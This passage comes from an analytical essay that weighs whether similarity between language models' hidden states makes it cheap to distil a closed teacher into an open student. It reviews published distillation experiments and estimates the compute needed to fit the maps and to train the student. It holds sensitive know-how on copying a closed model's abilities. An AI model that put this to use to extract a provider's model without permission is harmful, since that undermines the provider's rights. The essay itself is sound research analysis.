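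| Output matching, 16 tokens per position | 10.4% | 27.1% | 11,410 |
| Bridge | 11.2% | 30.8% | 5,333 |
| Bridge, then output matching | 13.6% | 33.9% | 7,169 |
| Teacher | 35.9% | 56.9% | 4,451 |

The bridge produced fewer correct attempts than the simpler form of output matching, and adding output matching afterwards didn't close the gap, even though that student had more training. *OPRD* emphasises the share of problems solved at least once, where the combination came first, leading output matching by six problems out of 143. The experimenters also chose the checkpoint with the best average on these same problems, which inflates the scores of all the trained students.

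The clearest effect is on the length of the answers. The untrained student rambled and repeated itself, while the bridged student's answers were nearly as short as the teacher's. Part of its gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning to finish an answer rather than from better mathematics. *OPRD* attributes the remaining inconsistency to the output head, which the bridge never trains. This is plausible and fits Han's finding that a model can have almost perfectly aligned hidden states and still predict text badly.

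### From GPT-2 to a DeepSeek design

Davey and Broman went further by using two language models with different kinds of layer. The teacher was the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. The student had 96 million parameters and six layers of the type used in DeepSeek-V3, but without expert routing. These layers differ from GPT-2's in their form of attention, how they encode word order and their activation function. Both models had a width of 768, so Davey and Broman left out the projector and compared coordinates directly. They paired the six student layers with every other teacher layer and trained on about two billion tokens.

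Training the student to match the teacher's hidden states ran to completion, but a notable gap to the teacher remained. Davey and Broman take this as a practical limit on how different the two models can be.

In block-by-block training, each student block is trained separately to take the teacher's hidden state as input and produce the teacher's next hidden state. This was not feasible because, according to Davey and Broman, the student's blocks could not use inputs in the teacher's representation.

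Differing architectures can't be the whole story, however, because the same method also failed within the GPT-2 family. There the student had the teacher's design, except for feed-forward networks half as wide:

| Student trained with | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 107 |
| Output probabilities | 134 |
| Hidden states, whole student at once | 98 |
| Hidden states, block by block | 245,281 |
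| Block by block, then whole student | 110 |
| Teacher | 37 |

A student block trained on the teacher's clean states gets no training on the slightly wrong states it will receive from the preceding student block in use. If each block enlarges the error it receives by half, an error of 1% grows to about 86% after eleven more blocks. Training the whole student at once avoids this mismatch, because every layer learns on the inputs it will get in use.

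Even then, matching hidden states closed only about 9% of the log-perplexity gap between the teacher and a student trained without one. Matching outputs did worse than training without a teacher, which suggests that its settings were poor, so I would not read much into the comparison between output matching and hidden-state matching.

A low matching loss can be misleading too. Davey and Broman distilled BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, into a student with half as many layers. Training the student block by block reached a matching loss of 0.077, compared with 0.408 for training it as a whole. But the block-by-block student was worse at predicting missing words, with a perplexity of 297, against 41 for the student matched as a whole and 14 for one trained without a teacher. After further training on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, the student matched as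 a whole scored 80.3%, the block-by-block student 79.1% and the student without a teacher 77.3%. Matching had given both students useful hidden states, although at first they predicted missing words much less well than the student without a teacher.

### When the tokenizers differ

In a second test of the bridge, *OPRD* kept the Qwen student but used a teacher from another developer, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Its width is 3,072, and its vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, compared with the student's 151,000. The bridge used four components instead of eight. The student's correct attempts rose from 2.8% to 5.0%, while the teacher scored 50.0%.

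*OPRD* also reports that the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 4.5% to 21.3%, but its baselines are inconsistent. On one of the three problem sets, the untrained student is reported to have solved 3.5% of the problems at least once but to have got 7.5% of its attempts right. The share of problems solved at least once can't be lower than the average share of correct attempts, so at least one of these baselines is wrong. Since it might be the average, the gain of 2.2 points is also uncertain.

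The comparison with output matching, which "collapses" in this test, is also less informative than it looks. Token 5,000 means different things in the two vocabularies, so comparing their probabilities directly was bound to fail. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) describes one better method, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same piece of text, however many tokens each uses. A piece of several tokens has too many alternatives to list, so the loss uses only two outcomes, this piece or anything else.

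That leaves one number per piece, which gives the student little to learn from. The experimenters therefore added a hidden-state loss, with a trained projector, at the last token of each matched piece. They tested it by giving existing models a new tokenizer, with the original model as the teacher and the switched model as the student. When Gemma 2 2B switched to Qwen's tokenizer, the hidden-state loss lowered the average benchmark score from 55.5 to 55.0. When Llama 3.2 3B switched to reading single bytes, a much bigger change, the loss raised the score from 45.3 to 47.0.

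The paper recommends the hidden-state loss for some cases where the student and teacher share an architecture. But both pairs in the test shared one, so the test can't show whether the loss would help less when the architectures differ.

The same paper distilled a maths-specialised Llama model with 8 billion parameters into Gemma 2 2B, which has a different design and tokenizer. This run used the settings for ordinary tokenizers, which omit the hidden-state loss. The student scored 51.7% on two maths tests after training on written solutions alone, and 53.3% when the teacher's probabilities were added. The teacher scored 74.6%. Each student score had a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the teacher's probabilities added little to what the student learned from the written solutions.

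### Students that begin with the teacher's weights

Converting a transformer into a recurrent model can take far less training than building one from scratch, but such conversions start from the teacher's own weights. The experimenter replaces the attention mechanism and keeps most of the rest, including the feed-forward networks that hold much of what the model has learned. These conversions therefore don't show that a student of any design can learn a teacher's computation with little training.

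Davey and Broman replaced GPT-2's attention with linear attention, which can run as a recurrent model. Without distillation, the converted model reached a perplexity of 53.5. Training the new attention to match the original attention's outputs, followed by ordinary training, lowered this only to 52.0. Most of the performance came from the weights the student kept from GPT-2.

The tokenizer conversions also start with the teacher's layers. Because Gemma kept all of its layers, it needed relatively little training to reach an average score of 55.1, compared with 58.0 before the conversion. Davey and Broman built their BERT students from the teacher's layers too. An outsider can't copy layers from a closed teacher, so these low training requirements don't apply there.

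A student that shares the teacher's design can still perform poorly. Swift and Psounis also tried students that were shallower versions of the teacher. After 100 million tokens of distillation, these scored 25.9% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. The ordinary pretrained student, which shared no weights with the teacher, scored about 41.6%. A good open model is therefore a more realistic starting point for an outsider than a new network that copies the teacher's design.

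### Does initial similarity predict success?

If convergence makes distillation cheaper, students whose hidden states already resemble the teacher's should learn faster or end up better. None of these experiments tests this directly. *OPRD* comes closest, because it applies hidden-state matching to three pairs of models with very different starting points. In the pair not yet described, the teacher was the student itself after further reinforcement learning, so the two shared coordinates and needed no projector. The table shows how much of the initial gap in correct attempts each method closed:

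| Teacher and student | Hidden-state matching | Best output matching |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before and after further training | 95% | 83% |
| Two sizes of Qwen3 | 25% | 38% |
| Phi-4-mini and Qwen3 | 5% | Failed |

The hypothesis predicts this order. Both methods worked in the two pairs with a shared vocabulary, but matching hidden states beat matching outputs only when the student already shared the teacher's coordinates. Before training, that student's final hidden states had a cosine similarity of about 95% with the teacher's. But the pairs also differ in many other ways. The first student already got 39% of its attempts right, against the teacher's 55%, so it had far less to learn. The first pair also compared complete hidden states, while the others compared only eight or four components.

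Swift and Psounis draw a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. Their student did slightly worse with a larger teacher (43.0%) or a teacher trained further on the same text (43.2%) than with the original one (43.6%). They suggest that students benefit from teachers with more closely aligned hidden states, but they did not measure the alignment, and the differences are small enough to be noise.

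There is better evidence that similarity between *outputs* helps distillation. *OPRD* cites work by Li and colleagues, who found that distillation works better when the student and teacher agree more on the most likely next tokens. This may not carry over to hidden states, because two models can agree on the next token and still represent their inputs differently.

A proper test of whether initial similarity speeds up training would use the same student and training text with several equally capable teachers that differ in how well a linear map from the student's hidden states predicts theirs. If the student reached the same loss in fewer tokens with the better-predicted teachers, that would be evidence that similarity helps. Without such a test, a good linear fit shows that the student's hidden states already contain much of the information in the teacher's, but not that the student will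 learn the rest faster.

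## What the map saves in the total cost

Fitting an affine map accounts for very little of the computation in distillation. For example, the student and teacher could be the two open models that Kotama and colleagues joined, which each have about 7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. An experimenter might fit the map on 1.55 million token pairs, close to the 1.7 million positions that Ognev and colleagues used, and then train the student on 10 billion tokens.

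### Adding up one example

By the usual approximation, running a model takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes 6, because it also computes the changes to the weights, which takes about twice as many operations as running the model.

1. Least squares needs two matrix products, $H_S^\top H_S$ and $H_S^\top H_R$. Each takes $2 \times 1{,}550{,}000 \times 4{,}096^2 \approx 5.2\times10^{13}$ operations, so together they take about $10^{14}$.
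2. Solving the resulting equations takes about $1.6\times10^{11}$ more, which is negligible.
3. Running the student over the 1.55 million tokens takes $2 \times 7\times10^9 \times 1.55\times10^6 \approx 2.2\times10^{16}$.
4. Training the student on 10 billion tokens takes $6 \times 7\times10^9 \times 10^{10} \approx 4.2\times10^{20}$.

Fitting the map takes a quarter of a millionth as much compute as the training. The fit and the student's run over the text together take 52 millionths, or about 0.005%. If the training cost a million dollars, getting the map for free would save about $52.

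Published fits are consistent with this. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) fits ridge regressions between the attention data that two models store for each token. Forming the first matrix product takes most of the fitting time there too, and the fits use only about 128,000 tokens. Kotama and colleagues' nonlinear adapter had 268.5 million parameters and trained for 416,000 steps on 4,096 pairs each, which took about $2.7\times10^{18}$ operations. That is about 26,000 times the compute of the affine fit, but still under 1% of the compute for the assumed training run.

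Using the map takes more compute than fitting it. A frozen map that converts one layer's hidden state for each of the 10 billion tokens adds about $6.7\times10^{17}$ operations, or 0.16% of the training compute. Separate maps for 32 layers would add about 5%.

The teacher also has to process the training text. A teacher with 7 billion parameters would need $1.4\times10^{20}$ operations, a third of the student's training compute. One that used 100 billion parameters per token would need $2\times10^{21}$, almost five times the student's training compute. The outsider would pay for this through the provider's prices. The number of training tokens therefore affects the total cost far more than the map does.

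### Is 10 billion tokens realistic?

Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) used the largest budgets among these experiments in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*. Their teachers were Llama-3.1 8B and Olmo-3 7B. They built each student by replacing the teacher's attention with a mixture of a recurrent mechanism and attention to a limited set of tokens, and keeping the teacher's other weights. They first trained only the new parts to match the teacher's attention outputs on 655 million tokens. They then trained the whole student to predict the next token and match the teacher's probabilities, on another 5 billion tokens for Llama and 20 billion for Olmo.

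Training on mathematics has used far fewer tokens. *OPRD* trained for 500 steps with 16 answers per step. At about 5,700 tokens per answer, that is roughly 46 million tokens. *OPMD* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 512 updates with eight answers each and a limit of 7,168 tokens per answer, which is at most 29 million tokens.

| Experiment | Training tokens | Student's starting point |
|---|---|---|
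| Shi, Li and colleagues, mathematics | At most 29 million | Another, smaller Qwen model |
| *OPRD*, mathematics | About 46 million | The model from which the teacher was trained |
| Swift and Psounis, web text | 100–500 million | A smaller model of the same family |
| Hauzenberger and colleagues, Llama | 5.7 billion | The teacher's own weights |
| Hauzenberger and colleagues, Olmo | 20.7 billion | The teacher's own weights |

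Ten billion tokens is therefore plausible for a broadly capable student, though far too many for a narrow task. It may well be too few for an outsider, who can't start from the teacher's weights.

Hauzenberger and colleagues' experiment also comes close to testing what having the map from the start would save. Their students began in the teachers' coordinates, so they needed no map, but they still trained on 5.7 to 20.7 billion tokens. Most of that training went beyond matching hidden states. The comparison isn't exact, because these students had to learn a new form of attention, but an unrelated student would probably have more to learn.

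### Where convergence could still save money

A better starting point could save a lot of compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on a trillion tokens would take $4.2\times10^{22}$ operations, a hundred times as many as the distillation in the example. An outsider avoids this by starting with an open model. But that saving comes from training that someone else has already done, and a fitted map saves little more.

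One could, for instance, rotate the student's weights so that its hidden states start in roughly the teacher's coordinates. The hidden-state loss would start lower, but the student would predict exactly the same text. At best, this saves the part of training in which a projector would have learned the rotation. Chen and colleagues trained their maps by gradient descent on about 200 million tokens, counting repeats, which is 2% of the assumed 10 billion, and they thought that half as many would probably do.

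A head start can also shrink as training continues. When Chen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, the converted autoencoder began with lower error than the randomly initialized one but improved more slowly. In their rough fits, error fell with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.14}$ from the converted start and as $C^{-0.16}$ from the random one.

The clearest measured benefits of a good starting point come from shared weights. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) converts an ordinary language model into a diffusion model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, and the hidden-state loss keeps it in the same coordinates as the teacher. Convergence between unrelated models may give a comparable advantage, but this is a conjecture.

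Hidden states can also reduce the number of training tokens needed. In *Late-to-Early Training*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the late layers of a pretrained model to guide the early layers of a language model ten times its size, with 1.4 billion parameters. This made training up to 1.6 times faster. If the same speed-up applied to the example, it would save about $1.6\times10^{20}$ operations, over 7,000 times what a free map would save. But the guiding model was the smaller one, so the result is weak evidence about copying a stronger teacher. It also doesn't show that more similar models give larger savings.

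Speed-ups measured partway through training can overstate the final saving. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) tests an alignment loss on a 150-million-parameter model that generates several tokens at once. While the learning rate was constant, the aligned model needed 53–59% of the steps to reach the unaligned model's final negative log-likelihood. After the learning rate had decayed, it needed 89% of the tokens in the one setting reported.

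The largest speed-up is in image generation, where *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites a 17.5-fold figure for REPA, which aligns an image generator's hidden states with those of DINOv2. According to *Don't Retrain, Align*, REPA showed that slow learning of representations can hold back image generators. A pretrained language model has already learned useful representations, so it probably has much less to gain.

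*OPRD* also reports training 1.44 times faster than output matching. Both methods ran for 500 steps, but each step was faster with the hidden-state loss because it doesn't require a score for every vocabulary entry. This speedup is unrelated to how similar the models were at the start.

The third possibility is reusing tools. Chen and colleagues measured a 30–50% saving on sparse autoencoders this way. An outsider could also convert a closed teacher's hidden states into an open model's coordinates and apply probes built for the open model. This would help analyse the teacher but would not train a student.

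Maps can also let one model reuse another's computation during inference. Kotama and colleagues' best combination stored 84.4% less attention data than Pythia and was about as accurate as RWKV. But RWKV alone stores no attention data, so anyone who wanted only that saving could use RWKV instead.

### The argument that copying is cheap

The best case for cheap copying doesn't depend on the price of the map. It treats a good map as a sign that the student has little left to learn:

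1. Capable language models represent text in similar ways.
2. A simple map can therefore predict most of a strong teacher's hidden states from those of a good open student.
3. A student whose hidden states predict the teacher's already does most of the teacher's work.
4. What the student lacks is small, and the teacher's hidden states show what it is.
5. A small, well-specified correction takes little training.

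If all five premises hold, a student could match the teacher with few resources. *OPRD* makes a similar argument, citing the platonic hypothesis as a reason to expect its bridge to work.

The last premise has good support when the others hold. In *OPRD*'s most successful pair, the teacher was a further-trained version of the student, and matching hidden states closed 95% of the accuracy gap. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter student on 46 million tokens takes about $4\times10^{17}$ operations, a thousandth of the compute in the example. But those models were similar because one came from the other, and the argument holds only if unrelated models are similar enough for the same result.

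### The part that the map fails to predict

The student doesn't need to copy what it already shares with the teacher. If a map can extract a feature from the student's hidden state, the student has already computed that feature. The teacher is better because it computes other features, or computes the same ones more accurately, and the map may fail to predict that difference. Convergence could then leave less to copy without making the rest easier to learn.

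Affine maps between RWKV and Pythia, and between Ognev and colleagues' four models, left 39–51% of the variance unexplained, which counts against the premise that little is missing. Some of that variance may be irrelevant to prediction, however, and *OPRD* treats the unshared part as noise.

That view is built into the formula *OPRD* uses to justify keeping only a few directions. The formula gives the error from keeping the teacher's $r$ largest principal components as

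$$\mathcal{E}(r) = \sum_{i>r}\lambda_i\rho_i^2 + \sum_{i\le r}\lambda_i(1-\rho_i^2),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$ and $\rho_i$ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the models align on it. Take a component with a variance of 1 and an alignment of 0.2. Dropping it adds 0.04 to the error, while keeping it adds 0.96. The formula therefore favours dropping the components on which the models disagree most, including any that the teacher has learned and the student hasn't.

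Chen and colleagues' next-token losses are a better test because they measure what the later layers can use. GPT-2 medium's loss was 0.30 lower than GPT-2 small's. Mapping the medium model's hidden states into the small model's narrower space and back lost only 0.04 of that advantage, but starting from the small model's own hidden states lost all of it.

The Pythia pair shows the same pattern, with about two-thirds of the larger model's advantage remaining after the round trip. The Gemma pair is inconclusive because the round trip alone reduced performance by more than the larger model's whole advantage.

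These results favour the reply, but part of the failure may come from how the maps were fitted. Shi, Li and colleagues used a projector to convert a teacher's hidden states and insert them into a student. The projector could severely disrupt the student's text when it was trained to minimise squared error, but it substantially improved the student's accuracy when it was trained on the student's final outputs. The teacher's states therefore contained useful information that the student lacked, and the student's later layers could use it if the map was suitable. A map from a small model to a large one might also do better than Chen and colleagues' maps if it were trained on predictions.

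Shi, Li and colleagues then trained students to produce such improved states without the teacher's help. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, a student with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 14.5% to 39.1% on AMC, a set of competition problems. With a much stronger mathematical teacher, it reached 40.2%. The teachers themselves scored 66.1% and 91.6%, so a gap of about 25 points between them led to a gap of about one point between the students, which is well within the noise for 40 problems. The students were still improving on AMC with longer training, so these results don't show that they had reached a limit, but they also give no evidence that a student could copy the stronger teacher's advantage with little training.

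The reply doesn't show that the part a map misses takes much training to learn. In *OPRD*'s pair of related models, the difference mattered a great deal but took little training to learn. For unrelated models, nobody seems to have measured how the amount of further training needed depends on how much a map leaves unexplained.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows variations of the example. The computation for the map includes running the student over the text, but neither column includes the teacher's computation.

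| Assumption | Map | Training | Map as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2.2\times10^{16}$ | $4.2\times10^{20}$ | 0.005% |
| Student with 0.5 billion parameters and width 1,024 | $1.6\times10^{15}$ | $3.0\times10^{19}$ | 0.005% |
| Unknown layer, so 32 maps | $2.5\times10^{16}$ | $4.2\times10^{20}$ | 0.006% |
| Unknown tokenizer, one pair per 500-token text | $1.1\times10^{19}$ | $4.2\times10^{20}$ | 2.6% |
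| Narrow task with 46 million training tokens | $2.2\times10^{16}$ | $1.9\times10^{18}$ | 1.1% |
| Narrow task and unknown tokenizer | $1.1\times10^{19}$ | $1.9\times10^{18}$ | 570% |

The student's size has almost no effect on the map's share of the total compute, because the compute for the map and for training both scale with the number of parameters. With $n$ tokens for the map and $D$ for training, the share is about $2n/6D$.

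Not knowing which student layer to align adds little compute to the fitting, since one run of the student provides the hidden states of all its layers. Choosing the wrong layer could add much more, and the layer with the best fit may not be the best one for training. Trying five candidate layers for a billion tokens each would add half the original training budget.

A different tokenizer is a minor problem if the outsider has access to it, because about a tenth more text makes up for the tokens that don't match. Without access, each text gives only one reliable pair, so each pair takes far more compute to collect. But pairs from separate texts are more independent, so fewer are needed. By the earlier sample-size arithmetic, using about 41,000 pairs would lower explained variance by only about four percentage points. With 500-token texts, collecting them would take 0.07% as much compute as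 the broad training run, or 15% as much as the narrow one.

Among these cases, the map can therefore become a noticeable expense only for a narrow task, and mainly when the tokenizer is unknown. Training for a narrow task also costs the least, less than a two-hundredth of the broad run. A partial gain in one skill is therefore affordable even without a good map, as *OPRD*'s output-matching results show. But the student may still not match the teacher. In Shi, Li and colleagues' best result with the strong mathematical teacher, the student remained about 50 points behind on AMC.
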